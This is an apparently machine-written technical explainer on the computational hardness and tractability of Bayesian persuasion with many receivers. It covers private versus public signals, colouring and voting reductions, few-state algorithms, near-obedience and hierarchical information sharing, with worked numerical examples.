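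A link and a label for its left end are then drawn at random. The receiver at the left end has the type for this label, the receiver at the right end has the type for the label that the rule requires, and everyone else has the type that never acts. The designer can get two receivers to act only if the designer's labelling matches the left label and satisfies the rule on that link. With L labels, the designer can get at least 1/(2L) if there is a perfect labelling, and at most 2ε/L in the other case. The second value is at most 4ε times the first. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, it is hard to approximate the designer's best value within any constant factor.

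Supermodular and anonymous objectives lose their easy solutions when receivers' types are unknown, because the set-choosing task changes. With known payoffs, the designer can choose any set of receivers. With unknown types, it has to choose exactly one signal for each receiver from a menu in which every signal has its own weight, and its payoff is an average over combinations of types. Supermodular functions are easy to maximise when the choice is free, but can be very hard to maximise when options exclude one another. Sorting fails for anonymous objectives because the same signal makes a receiver act in some combinations of types and not in others, so no single ranking is right for all combinations.

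Submodular objectives are easier to approximate, because good approximation methods exist for choosing one option from each of several sets. With a fixed number of types per receiver, Castiglioni and colleagues still achieve 1 − 1/e of the optimum, minus a small error. They extend both results to a designer who faces the same receivers repeatedly and learns their types only after each round. For submodular objectives, a fast algorithm's average payoff per round approaches at least 1 − 1/e of what the best single scheme would have earned in hindsight. For supermodular and anonymous objectives, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of that benchmark, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

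Knowledge of the receivers can therefore replace computing power. A designer who learns each client's type before writing faces the earlier problem, which a laptop can solve exactly if the objective is anonymous or supermodular. If an AI adviser persuades clients whom a human adviser could not, it may just have better information about what each client wants.

### Classifying a private-signal problem

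The following steps sort a given problem into one of these cases.

1. Check that the model fits. Each receiver should have two actions, see only her own signal, and be unaffected by what the others do. The number of actions matters a great deal. Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, study a single receiver who chooses a combination of items, such as an investor who picks a limited number of stocks, and prove that every constant ratio is NP-hard even when all payoffs are additive. Leaks matter too: Zabarnyi shows that supermodular objectives become NP-hard once some receivers see the signals of others.

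2. Count the receivers. With up to about twenty, a computer can try all of the roughly one million sets in each state, and the class of the objective makes no practical difference.

3. Ask how the designer knows the prior. An explicit list of states allows exact solutions. If the designer can only sample states, Dughmi and Xu's method draws a polynomial number of them, adds the state that has actually occurred, and solves the linear program for this short list. The result is slightly suboptimal and only ε-obedient.

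4. Ask whether the designer knows the receivers' payoffs. If it knows only their possible types, and these are few, an additive objective is still easy because the designer can treat each receiver separately. A submodular objective allows a ratio of 1 − 1/e. For supermodular and anonymous objectives in general, no constant ratio is available. If the number of types can grow without limit, even a single receiver is intractable.

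5. With known payoffs, add an arbitrary weight for each receiver to the objective and look for a fast way to find the best set. If there is one, the designer can compute an optimal scheme. This covers additive, supermodular and anonymous objectives, as well as combinations such as the supplier's regional bonuses.

6. If no such method turns up, check whether the objective is submodular. If it is also monotone, it allows a ratio of 1 − 1/e, and no fast algorithm can guarantee more for the whole class. A particular submodular objective may still be easier, like the professor's, which step 5 already solves exactly because it is anonymous.

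## Why the best public signal is hard to compute

An additive objective is the easiest kind for private signals, because the designer can persuade each receiver separately. Even for this objective, finding the best public signal is intractable. All receivers hear the same announcement and end up with the same belief, and each then decides according to her own payoffs, so the designer cannot freely choose who acts.

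Let p(θ) be the probability that the receivers give to state θ after an announcement. Receiver i acts if

Σ_θ p(θ) uᵢ(θ) ≥ 0.

There is one such inequality for each receiver, and a designer who values the number of receivers who act wants a belief that satisfies as many inequalities as possible. Cheng, Cheung and colleagues (2015) prove in *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* that, for some fixed error, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a belief within that error of the largest possible share of inequalities satisfied, unless P = NP. A full scheme needs several such beliefs, which must also average out to the prior, and Dughmi and Xu extend the argument to this case.

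The number of states matters more for public signals than for private signals with known payoffs, where the designer's objective made the problem hard even with two states. With a public signal and two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and each receiver acts on one side of a threshold, so the designer can try all the thresholds. The hard cases below have many states.

### From a graph to a signalling problem

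A graph is a network of linked points called vertices. An independent set is a set of vertices with no links among them. A colouring gives linked vertices different colours, so the vertices of any one colour form an independent set.

Dughmi and Xu turn a graph with n vertices into a signalling problem in which each vertex stands for both a receiver and a state. The n states are equally likely, and the designer's payoff is the share of receivers who act. Receiver i's payoff from acting is

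- 1/2 in state i, her own state;
- −1 in the state of any vertex linked to hers;
- −1/(4n) in every other state.

Whatever the designer announces, the receivers who act form an independent set, meaning no two of them are linked. Each receiver gains only in her own state and loses 1 in the state of any receiver linked to her. So if i and j are linked, i acts only if she thinks her own state is at least twice as likely as j's (p(i)/2 ≥ p(j)), and j acts only if she thinks the reverse. Both conditions can hold only if p(i) and p(j) are both zero. But then neither receiver can gain, and each would lose at least 1/(4n) in every state that is still possible, so both refuse.

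The designer can also persuade any independent set it manages to find. Suppose it announces only that the state is one of the s vertices in such a set. Each member gives probability 1/s to her own state and 1/s to each of the other s − 1 states, none of which is linked to hers. Her expected gain from acting is

(1/s) × [1/2 − (s − 1)/(4n)].

This is more than 1/(4s), because (s − 1)/(4n) is less than 1/4. The loss of 1/(4n) is therefore just enough to deter receivers whose own state is ruled out, but not the members of the set.

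A colouring of the whole graph gives a complete scheme in which the designer announces the colour of the true state. A colour with s vertices is announced with probability s/n, and a share s/n of the receivers then acts, so that colour adds (s/n)² to the designer's payoff. With c colours of equal size, the total is 1/c. The designer therefore wants a few large colour classes, and finding them is a classic hard problem in computer science.

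### The octahedron

An octahedron has six vertices, each linked to four others but not to the one opposite. The three opposite pairs are A and A′, B and B′, and C and C′, and each pair has its own colour. With n = 6, the small loss is 1/24.

| What the designer announces | Receiver A's expected gain from acting | Who acts | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1/2 − 4 − 1/24)/6 = −85/144 | Nobody | 0 |
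| The exact state | 1/2 in state A, negative in all others | The one receiver whose state it is | 1/6 |
| The colour of the state | 11/48 for her own colour, −1 for the others | Both receivers of that colour | 1/3 |

The figure of 11/48 is the obedience check for receiver A. When she hears her own colour, the state is A or A′ with equal probability, and she expects

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (−1/24) = 12/48 − 1/48 = 11/48.

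By symmetry, the same sum holds for the other five. Any three vertices of an octahedron include a linked pair, so no announcement can get more than two of the six to act. No public scheme can therefore do better than 1/3.

The designer must also group the right states. If it announced "A or B", where A and B are linked, receivers A and B would each expect 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/2 × 1 = −1/4 from acting, so nobody would act. The right pairs are obvious with six vertices, but with a thousand, no known method may be able to find them.

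Checking a signal is far easier than finding it. To check it, receiver A needs only the announced rule and her own six payoffs. She doesn't have to know how the designer found the colouring, or even that there is a graph. With 999 vertices and three equal colour classes, her sum has 333 terms, which a spreadsheet can add instantly.

The same payoffs cause no difficulty with private signals, because the designer doesn't need a colouring. The designer always tells each receiver to act in her own state and the opposite one. In the four linked states, the designer tells her to act with probabilities that add up to 11/24, which brings her expected gain from acting down to zero. On average, 59/144 of the receivers act, or about 41 percent.

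### No constant ratio for an additive objective

To prove hardness, Dughmi and Xu use a theorem by Khot and Saket about graphs that are almost colourable. Choose any whole number r of at least 1, any number of colours c of at least 2ʳ + 1, and any small ε above zero. It is then NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of graph:

- in the first, c independent sets of equal size cover all but a fraction ε of the vertices;
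- in the second, every independent set contains less than 1/cʳ⁺¹ of the vertices.

On a graph of the first kind, the designer can announce the colour of the state, or "uncoloured" if it has none. The designer announces each colour with probability (1 − ε)/c and persuades a share (1 − ε)/c of the receivers when doing so, so the expected share persuaded across all c colours is at least (1 − ε)²/c. On a graph of the second kind, the receivers persuaded by any announcement form an independent set, so the expected share persuaded is less than 1/cʳ⁺¹ under every scheme.

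With r = 3 and c = 9, the two values are about 1/9 and less than 1/6,561, which differ by a factor of about 729. If a fast algorithm always reached at least 1 percent of the optimum, its scheme on the first kind of graph would be worth at least about 1/900. No scheme on the second kind is worth that much, so the scheme's value would show which kind of graph the algorithm had been given. Increasing r makes the factor arbitrarily large, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any constant fraction of the best public value, even when the designer cares only about how many receivers act.

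The same graphs also rule out a PTAS with an additive error. With r = 1 and c = 3, the best value is almost 1/3 on the first kind of graph and less than 1/9 on the second. An algorithm that always came within 1/9 of the optimum would distinguish the two kinds.

The factor of 729 overstates a perfect designer's advantage in such a case. Large ratios appear only where even the best scheme persuades few receivers. Here it persuades only one in nine, so the advantage is about 11 percentage points. The largest absolute gap in this family of graphs is about 22 points, at r = 1 and c = 3.

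A modest designer can also solve the prosecutor-and-judge problem for one receiver alone and announce the result publicly. An additive payoff is a sum of n contributions, one from each receiver, and no contribution can exceed what the designer would get by concentrating on that receiver. Choosing the receiver who yields the highest payoff therefore achieves at least 1/n of the optimum, which is a poor guarantee for a large group.

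### Voting: no ratio at all

Under a k-vote rule, the designer gets 1 if at least k receivers act and 0 otherwise. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) studies this objective for a designer, such as a lobbyist, who wants a particular candidate to win. Its first example is easy to solve. Three voters face three equally likely states, and each has a different favourite. A voter gets 1 from voting for the designer's candidate in her favourite state and −1 in the other two. Voting for the rival always gives her −1/4. The designer's candidate needs two votes to win.

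If the designer reveals nothing, each voter expects −1/3 from the candidate and prefers the rival, who gives them −1/4. If it reveals the state, only one voter supports the candidate. The candidate loses in both cases. The designer can instead rule out one of the two states that did not occur, chosen by a coin toss. The two remaining states are then equally likely, and the two voters who each favour the candidate in one of them expect 0 from the candidate. This is more than the rival's −1/4, so both support the candidate, who always wins.

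In general, a designer cannot determine in polynomial time whether a winning announcement exists, unless P = NP. Castiglioni and colleagues show this using an NP-hard problem about overlapping sets, which can be pictured as scheduling. There are m people and n evenings, and each person is free on some of the evenings. The problem is to decide whether there are g people who have at least q free evenings in common.

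The corresponding election has one state for each evening, all equally likely. Each person in the puzzle is a voter who gains 1 from the designer's candidate if she is free on the evening that occurs and loses n² if she is busy. Each evening also has m voters of its own, who gain 1 from the candidate if that evening occurs and lose 1/(q − 1) if another does, where q is at least 2. The candidate needs g + mq votes to win.

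1. The voters attached to an evening support the candidate only if they think that evening has probability at least 1/q. At most q evenings can meet this condition at once, and q of them do so only if the announcement leaves exactly those evenings possible and makes them equally likely.
2. If fewer than q evenings meet it, the candidate gets at most m(q − 1) votes from evening voters and m from the people in the puzzle. That makes mq, which is too few. A winning announcement must therefore leave exactly q equally likely evenings.
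3. Those evenings supply mq votes, so at least g people must supply the rest. Anyone who is busy on even one of the q evenings has a 1/q chance of losing n², which outweighs everything she could gain. The g supporters must therefore be free on all q evenings, so they solve the puzzle.

Conversely, a designer who knows a solution can announce whether the state is one of the q shared evenings and win with probability at least q/n. The value of the best scheme is therefore positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero otherwise.

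A small case shows how abruptly the value can change. Ana is free on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, Ben on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and Cal on Monday and Thursday. We want two people with two evenings in common. The election has 15 voters, and the candidate needs 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 votes. The announcement "Tuesday or Wednesday" gets the six voters attached to those evenings, plus Ana and Ben, so the designer wins half the time. Now suppose Ben becomes busy on Wednesday. No two people share two evenings any more, no announcement gets more than seven votes, and the designer's chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 0. (Private signals would still win this second election at least 15 times in 16, because the designer could recruit a different random group of evening voters each time.)

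An algorithm that guarantees any fraction of the optimum, however small, must find a winning scheme whenever one exists, so it would solve the puzzle. This rules out even guarantees that shrink as the electorate grows, such as the 1/n available for additive objectives. The same result holds for plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins, even with only two candidates.

Voting objectives are harder than additive ones because partial success is worth nothing. With an additive objective, a designer who persuades one receiver has gained something and can try to persuade more. Under a k-vote rule, k − 1 votes are worth no more than none, so the designer can't fall back on persuading fewer receivers. With private signals, sorting gives an exact solution for anonymous objectives like this one. Sorting fails with a public signal because there may be no single belief at which the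 k receivers who are individually easiest to persuade all act.

Tolerating small losses for the receivers makes the voting problem easier, but it is still hard. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* proves that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, finding an ε-obedient scheme with any guaranteed ratio takes at least roughly quasi-polynomial time for a small enough fixed ε.

### Worst cases and typical cases

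These proofs concern instances built to be hard, and some features of those instances would be odd in a real group. The colouring construction has as many states as receivers, and each receiver gains in only one state. In the voting construction with 100 evenings, a voter may lose 10,000 times as much from the wrong outcome as she can gain from the right one.

The obedience margins are also small. In the graph with 999 vertices and three equal colour classes, a receiver who hears her own colour expects to gain only about 0.00125 by acting, on a scale where a bad outcome is a loss of 1. If the designer slightly misjudged the receivers' payoffs, nobody might act, and a better colouring algorithm would not help. The theorems assume that the designer knows every payoff exactly.

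Random graphs are a natural test of whether typical instances are easier. Suppose Dughmi and Xu's payoffs come from a large graph in which a coin toss decides each link. A simple greedy method colours the vertices one at a time, giving each the first colour that none of its neighbours has. By a classical result, this usually produces colour classes about half as large as the largest independent set. Announcing the colour then earns the designer at least about half of the best possible value. Unlimited computing power could therefore roughly double the payoff on such graphs, whereas the factor is unbounded in the worst case.

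Cheng and colleagues have a hardness result for random instances, but for an unusual objective. It relies on the planted clique problem, in which an algorithm must distinguish an ordinary random graph from one where k chosen vertices have all been linked to one another. In a graph with a million vertices, known polynomial-time methods need k to be roughly 1,000, while a quasi-polynomial method works with k at about 40. Many computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method works when k is far below 1,000.

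In Cheng and colleagues' construction, a receiver's payoff is 1 in the states linked to hers and 0 in the rest. A uniform belief over the planted group gives its members an expected payoff close to 1 and everyone else about 1/2. The objective is the k-th highest expected payoff, minus the (k+1)-th highest, plus the lowest. Its maximum is close to 1 with a planted group and at most slightly above 3/4 without one. An algorithm that came close enough to the optimum on nearly all these random instances would therefore detect the planted group and refute the conjecture.

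So random instances can be hard for some objectives. But the objective in this result falls when the receiver just outside the top k becomes more optimistic, which makes no sense for a designer who wants more people to act. The result is also about choosing a single belief rather than a whole scheme. It therefore provides little evidence about typical cases with additive or voting objectives.

Neither Dughmi and Xu nor Castiglioni and colleagues test algorithms on realistic data. Castiglioni and colleagues leave it to future work to identify special classes of election in which a designer can find the best public scheme efficiently. A designer may also already know the structure of its audience. For example, a sales manager who knows which customers have compatible needs in effect has the colouring, and can announce the right groups without searching for them.

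## When public signals become tractable

The colouring and voting constructions rely on many states, receivers who reject any advice even slightly worse than their alternative, and receivers who judge each announcement by itself. If one of these features is missing, a fast algorithm may exist. A designer would first check whether there are only a few states, because relying on this does not harm the receivers. The other two changes weaken the obedience condition, which may harm them.

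### Few states

With d states, a belief is a list of d probabilities, and receiver i is indifferent between acting and not acting when Σ_θ p(θ) uᵢ(θ) = 0. The beliefs that satisfy this equation form a boundary, and she acts only on one side of it. The boundary is a point on a line when there are two states, a straight line across a triangle when there are three, and a hyperplane in general. The boundaries of all n receivers divide the space of beliefs into regions, and the same receivers act throughout each region.

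Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, uses these regions to compute the best public scheme exactly. A classical result in geometry shows that n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most on the order of nᵈ regions. So for a fixed number of states, only polynomially many sets of receivers can ever act together. With three states and 100 receivers, there are at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of receivers.

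One signal per region is enough, because the designer can merge public signals that lead the same receivers to act. Xu's algorithm finds the regions by adding one receiver at a time and splitting every region that receiver's boundary crosses. It then solves the linear program for public signals using only the sets of receivers that correspond to a region.

Suppose a seed company knows whether the coming season will be wet, while four farmers know only that the probability is 0.4. The company publishes a forecast, and each farmer decides whether to buy its seed.

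- Farmer A gains 4 in a wet season and loses 1 in a dry one, so she buys if the probability of a wet season is at least 0.2.
- Farmer B gains 1 or loses 1, so he buys at 0.5 or more.
- Farmer C has land that floods. She loses 2 in a wet season and gains 3 in a dry one, so she buys at 0.6 or less.
- Farmer D gains 1 in a wet season and loses 4 in a dry one, so he buys at 0.8 or more.

| Probability of a wet season | Who buys | Sales |
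|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | C | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | A and C | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | A, B and C | 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | A and B | 2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | A, B and D | 3 |

Only five of the 16 possible sets appear, so the linear program has ten unknowns, one for each set in each state. To maximise expected sales, the company should produce a belief of 0.5 with probability 2/3 and a belief of 0.2 with probability 1/3. These average to 0.4, as they must, and expected sales are 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3. Expected sales would be 2 if the company said nothing and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 if it revealed the truth. The company achieves the optimum by announcing "A, B and C should buy" before 5/6 of wet seasons and 5/9 of dry ones, and "A and C should buy" otherwise.

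A different objective changes only the last column. If the company needs at least three buyers to justify a delivery, it should produce a belief of 0.5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise reveal that the season will be dry, which gets it three buyers 80 percent of the time. The shape of the objective doesn't affect the difficulty, because the company only has to evaluate the objective once per region. With private signals, however, the problem is NP-hard for submodular objectives even with two states.

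Ties can make the designer's problem harder. Suppose the two states are equally likely and every receiver gains 1 from acting in one state and loses 1 from acting in the other. If the designer says nothing, every receiver is indifferent, and a designer who can break ties may choose any of the 2ⁿ sets of receivers to act. Finding the best set is then as hard as maximising the objective directly. Xu rules this out by assuming that the payoff lists of any d receivers are linearly independent, which for two states means that no two receivers share a threshold. For monotone objectives, ties are harmless because the designer wants every indifferent receiver to act.

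Xu calls the result fixed-parameter tractable in the number of states. Complexity theorists usually reserve that term for algorithms in which the parameter does not affect the exponent of n, but here it does. With 100 receivers and ten states, the upper bound on the number of regions is about two trillion, and just 20 independent yes-or-no facts produce about a million states. A receiver with k actions adds k(k − 1)/2 boundaries, one for each pair of actions.

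### Nearly obedient receivers

When there are many states, the designer can search a limited list of coarse beliefs. Cheng and colleagues study this approach through a problem they call mixture selection. It starts from a table A with a row for each receiver and a column for each state, which holds the payoffs uᵢ(θ), scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For a belief x, the product Ax lists every receiver's expected gain from acting. The task is to

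maximise g(Ax) over all beliefs x,

where g is the designer's payoff as a function of these expected gains. For example, g might be the share of receivers whose expected gain is at least 0.

The algorithm relies on the same principle as an opinion poll. Take the best belief x, draw s states at random from it, and let the observed frequencies form a new belief. A given receiver's expected gain changes by more than δ with probability at most α, provided that

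s ≥ 2 ln(2/α) / δ².

The required number of draws, s, does not depend on the number of receivers or states. The designer can therefore search only coarse beliefs, whose probabilities are multiples of 1/s. With m states, there are at most mˢ of these. Replacing each belief in an optimal scheme with its random coarse version keeps the average belief equal to the prior, so a linear program over the coarse beliefs finds a scheme that is almost as good.

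Sampling introduces two kinds of error. A few receivers' expected gains may change a lot, so the objective must not drop sharply when a small random share of receivers switch actions. Cheng and colleagues call this property noise stability. The other receivers' gains change only slightly, but a receiver who was exactly indifferent, like the judge in the prosecutor's scheme, may now expect a tiny loss and refuse. The method therefore needs receivers who still act when they expect to lose at most δ. If they do, the expected share of receivers persuaded by Cheng and colleagues' algorithm is within ε of the largest share that any exactly obedient scheme can achieve. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and in m raised to the power ln(1/ε)/δ².

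That exponent makes the result mostly theoretical. With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the designer needs 738 draws. For ten states, this gives about 2 × 10²⁰ coarse beliefs, far more than the two trillion regions that 100 receivers create. There are fewer coarse beliefs than regions only with more than about 750 receivers, and by then there are too many of either to search.

For majority voting, Cheng and colleagues also have to lower the winning share of the vote from 0.5 to 0.5 − δ, because losing a few votes could otherwise turn a certain win into a certain defeat. The threshold in a real election is fixed, but the designer can apply the same argument to a target of 0.5 + δ. If voters tolerate a loss of δ, the designer can win an actual majority almost as often as the best exactly obedient scheme wins a share of 0.5 + δ.

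### Submodular objectives and noise

Xu extends the method to submodular objectives that do not depend on the state. Suppose the designer wants the set S to act, but the actual set T is noisy. Each member of S drops out with probability at most ε, and each outsider joins with probability at most ε. These mistakes may be correlated in any way. Xu proves that, for any submodular objective f that is never negative,

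E[f(T)] ≥ (1 − 2ε) f(S),

and that the factor improves to 1 − ε if f is also monotone.

The proof bounds the average of f under the most damaging noise. If two sets T and T′ can both occur, shifting equal probability from each of them to their union and their intersection leaves every receiver's chance of acting the same. Because f is submodular, the shift cannot raise its average. Repeating this step leaves a chain of sets, each inside the next. If ε is below 1/2, every member of S acts more often than any outsider, so S is one of the sets in the chain. Its probability is at least (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, which gives the bound. For a monotone f, the worst noise adds no outsiders, so S has probability at least 1 − ε.

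Supermodular objectives have no comparable protection. Suppose nine receivers should all act, and each fails to act with probability 0.05. If the designer needs only one of them to act, the chance of success is at least 0.95 however the failures are correlated. If the designer needs all nine, which is a supermodular objective, and no two ever fail together, the chance falls to 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.55.

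If receivers tolerate a loss of ε, for any fixed ε, Xu's polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a fraction 1 − ε of the best value achievable with exact obedience when the objective is monotone and submodular. If the objective is submodular but not monotone, the algorithm guarantees about half, because the designer must also choose which nearly indifferent receivers should act, and that choice is hard. But Xu adapts the colouring argument to show that, with a tolerance of only 1/(4n), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction unless P = NP, even when the objective is the number of receivers who act.

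For monotone submodular objectives and two states, Xu proves that no comparable algorithm exists for private signals unless P = NP. A public belief largely determines who acts, so the designer only has to evaluate f, whereas with private signals the designer still has to search for the best set of receivers.

### The limit for general objectives

Even with nearly obedient receivers, the k-vote rule remains hard if its threshold is not relaxed. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *Public Bayesian Persuasion* derives its lower bound from a game about a 3-SAT formula of size n. A referee sorts the formula's variables and conditions into about √n groups each. One player gives values to a random group of variables. A second player, who cannot communicate with the first, gives values to the variables in a random group of conditions. They win if the second player's values satisfy every condition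 in the group and the two players agree on any variables they share. They can always win if the formula has a solution, and otherwise they lose with at least some fixed probability.

Each answer covers roughly √n variables, so there are about N = 2^√n possible answers. Under the hypothesis, solving the formula requires 2^(δn) steps, which is about N^(δ log N) and so quasi-polynomial in N. The construction turns the answers into states, so that a belief describes how the players answer, and the voters' payoffs reward beliefs that correspond to consistent answers. If the formula has a solution, some scheme makes the candidate win every time. If not, no belief produces k votes, even among voters who tolerate a small fixed loss. An algorithm with any guaranteed approximation ratio would therefore distinguish the two cases. Cheng and colleagues avoid this hardness result by also lowering the number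 of votes needed.

*Public Bayesian Persuasion* also gives an algorithm whose running time matches the lower bound, up to lower-order factors in the exponent. The algorithm takes enough draws to make every receiver's expected payoffs accurate at the same time, so the objective no longer has to be stable under noise. The number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of receivers. For 100 receivers with two actions each, and error parameters of 0.1, the formula gives about 29,000 draws, and each doubling of the group adds about 2,200. The algorithm works with any number of actions and with objectives that depend on the state, provided the designer can quickly choose well among the receivers' nearly best actions.

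### What near-obedience costs receivers

A receiver's tolerance for small losses helps the designer even when nothing is hard to compute. Suppose the judge in the prosecutor's case accepts an expected loss of up to 0.1. Convicting rather than acquitting gains her 2p − 1 when she thinks the defendant is guilty with probability p, so she now convicts when p is at least 0.45 instead of 0.5. The prosecutor can then raise the conviction rate from 0.6 to 0.3/0.45, or 2/3, and the judge is right 63 percent of the time, down from 70 percent.

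In a large group, the effect can be so strong that the designer no longer needs the colouring. Take the colouring payoffs with 999 receivers in three equal colour classes, and suppose each receiver is linked to 60 others. Announcing the colour persuades a third of the receivers to act. If the designer says nothing, each receiver expects to lose only about 0.06 by acting, so receivers who tolerate a loss of 0.1 would all act. This triples the designer's payoff but leaves each receiver with an expected loss.

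Unless P = NP, no fast method can turn every nearly obedient scheme into an exactly obedient one while keeping a constant fraction of its value. Combined with Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, such a method would guarantee a constant ratio for additive objectives, which is NP-hard.

The definition of the tolerance matters too. Xu and *Public Bayesian Persuasion* write the condition for a recommendation to act as

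Σ_θ λ(θ) π(θ, S) uᵢ(θ) ≥ −ε, for each set S and each receiver i in S.

This standard multiplies the receiver's loss by the probability of the signal. With ε = 0.05, any recommendation that occurs at most 5 percent of the time passes, however harmful it is. The algorithms meet a stricter standard, under which a receiver loses at most ε on average given the signal she has seen. An auditor should require the stricter standard, and can test it by sampling when the scheme is too large to inspect.

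Near-obedience is reasonable when receivers cannot estimate their own payoffs to within ε, when finding a better choice would take effort worth more than ε to them, or when the designer can compensate them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that, in some settings, a designer could realistically sway voters who are almost indifferent, and a seller could offer a discount worth ε. The assumption is weaker for large or repeated decisions. If payoffs range from a loss of $10,000 to a gain of $10,000, a tolerance of 0.1 allows an average loss of $1,000 per decision. The model also assumes that every nearly indifferent receiver, not just some of them, does what the designer prefers.

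### Adopting or abandoning an adviser as a whole

Xu's other relaxation changes what receivers can choose. Each receiver decides once, before any signal arrives, whether to follow all of the adviser's recommendations or none of them. If she abandons the adviser, she acts on the prior alone. If xᵢ(θ) is again the total probability that the scheme tells receiver i to act in state θ, she adopts the adviser when

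Σ_θ λ(θ) xᵢ(θ) uᵢ(θ) ≥ max{ Σ_θ λ(θ) uᵢ(θ), 0 }.

The left side is her expected gain from following the advice, relative to never acting. The right side is her expected gain from the better of always acting and never acting. Xu calls such schemes cce-persuasive, after coarse correlated equilibrium, a game theory concept in which players choose only whether to follow a mediator.

The condition compares averages over all signals, so a receiver may follow a recommendation that she knows is bad for her. In the fellowship example, programme A refused to make an award when it could see that the professor had told B not to make one. Averaged over all students, however, following the professor's advice gives A an expected gain of 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, the same as never making an award. If A has to accept or reject the advice as a whole, it can accept, and the professor's payoff rises from 2/3 to 1.

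This is the same payoff that the professor got from private letters, and algebra shows why. Private obedience to a recommendation to act requires the left side of the adoption condition to be at least 0. Private obedience to a recommendation not to act requires, after rearranging, the same left side to be at least Σ_θ λ(θ) uᵢ(θ). Together, these two requirements are the adoption condition. So when receivers have two actions and no externalities, a public adviser whom they must accept or reject as a whole can achieve the same outcomes as private signals. With more actions, the adoption condition is easier to satisfy than private obedience.

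Xu's equivalence theorem therefore resembles the one for private signals. For any class of objectives that includes the constant 0, there is a fast algorithm for finding the best scheme of this kind if and only if there is one for the same set-choosing task, with arbitrary weights for the receivers.

Dughmi and Xu's earlier theorem required monotone objectives. Xu removes that requirement, so the result also covers a designer who wants to keep some receivers from acting. The proof again uses two states, one where the designer's payoff is always 0 and one where it is f. The receivers' payoffs set a maximum on how often some of them can act in the second state and a minimum on how often the others must act.

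The same objectives are therefore easy or hard as with private signals, and voting becomes easy again. In the election where Ben was busy on Wednesday, no ordinary public announcement could win, but an adviser whom voters had adopted as a whole could win at least 15 times in 16.

Xu motivates the model with software such as Google Maps and Yelp, whose users can follow the recommendations or rely on what they already know. Checking every recommendation would defeat the purpose of using the software. The model fits better still when users let a program act for them, for example by placing trades. By definition, users who adopt the adviser do at least as well on average as they would without it. Near-obedience does not guarantee this.

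However, if a single subscription covers several decisions, the adviser can keep users loyal with helpful advice about one while steering them against their interests in another. Users limit this when they override individual recommendations, as drivers do when they refuse an odd detour. If they can judge each public announcement separately, the ordinary obedience conditions apply again and the designer faces the original hard problem.

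## Signals that some receivers share

So far, every signal has gone either to one receiver or to all of them. In many real channels, some receivers share signals that others don't see. A head of department may read what a supplier sends to her managers, and a campaign may deliver the same leaflet to every house in a district. One receiver dominates another if she sees every signal the other sees. All receivers dominate each other when the signal is public, and none does when signals are private.

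### A supplier and three managers

Zabarnyi compares several arrangements in the earlier three-receiver example. A supplier gets a payoff of 1 if at least two of three managers buy a product, which is good or bad with equal probability. Manager 1 buys if she thinks the probability that it is good is at least 1/2, while managers 2 and 3 require at least 2/3.

| Who sees what | Supplier's best value |
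|---|---|
| Each manager sees only her own signal | 1 |
| Manager 1 sees all the signals, 2 and 3 only their own | 5/6 |
| A chain: 1 sees all the signals, 2 sees her own and 3's, 3 only her own | 3/4 |
| Everyone sees the same signal | 3/4 |

The private scheme worth 1 fails if manager 1 can read the others' signals. She sees two "buy" signals when the product is good and one when it is bad, so she always knows which it is. At least two managers then buy only when the product is good, and the supplier's value falls to 1/2.

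The supplier can recover most of the loss by sometimes sending mixed signals about a good product too. In the table below, signals are written as recommendations.

| Manager 2 reads | Manager 3 reads | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Manager 1's belief that it is good | Who buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Don't buy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 and 2 |
| Don't buy | Buy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 and 3 |
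| Buy | Buy | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | All three |
| Don't buy | Don't buy | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | Nobody |

Manager 2 reads "buy" for two-thirds of good products and one-third of bad ones, so when she reads it, she believes the product is good with probability exactly 2/3. At least two managers buy each good product, and at least two buy each of two-thirds of the bad ones, so the supplier gets 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6.

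No scheme does better under this arrangement. Let x be the probability that the product is bad and manager 1 buys it with exactly one of the others. Let y be the probability that it is bad and both of the others buy. Manager 1 buys in the first case only if good products produce the same signals with probability at least x. Only one of the others buys a good product when it produces those signals, so the probabilities that 2 and 3 buy a good product add up to at most x + 2(1/2 − x) = 1 − x. Each of them can buy bad products at most half as often as good ones, so x + 2y ≤ (1 − x)/2, or 3x + 4y ≤ 1. Therefore x + y is at most 1/3, and adding the 1/2 probability that the product is good gives an upper bound of 5/6.

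In the chain, two managers can buy only if manager 2 or manager 3 buys. Whenever manager 3 buys, the product is good with probability at least 2/3. When manager 3 refuses and manager 2 buys, the probability is also at least 2/3, because manager 2 has seen manager 3's signal. If the supplier succeeds with probability p, then 2p/3 ≤ 1/2, so p is at most 3/4. A public signal already achieves 3/4.

### Why a single line of command helps

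A hierarchy is a forest if each receiver has at most one direct superior. A superior may have many subordinates. For example, several companies, each with its own chair, branch heads and managers, form a forest. Zabarnyi proves that a designer can compute the optimum for any forest in polynomial time when there are two states, no externalities, and a monotone objective that is additive or anonymous.

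Forests are manageable because the designer can nest the signals. It draws the chair's information from the state, each branch head's from the chair's, and each manager's from the branch head's, adding noise at each step. Superiors can then read everything below them without learning anything new about the state. In the scheme worth 5/6, for example, manager 1 learns whether the product is good, bad or unclear, and if it is unclear, a coin toss decides which of the others reads "buy".

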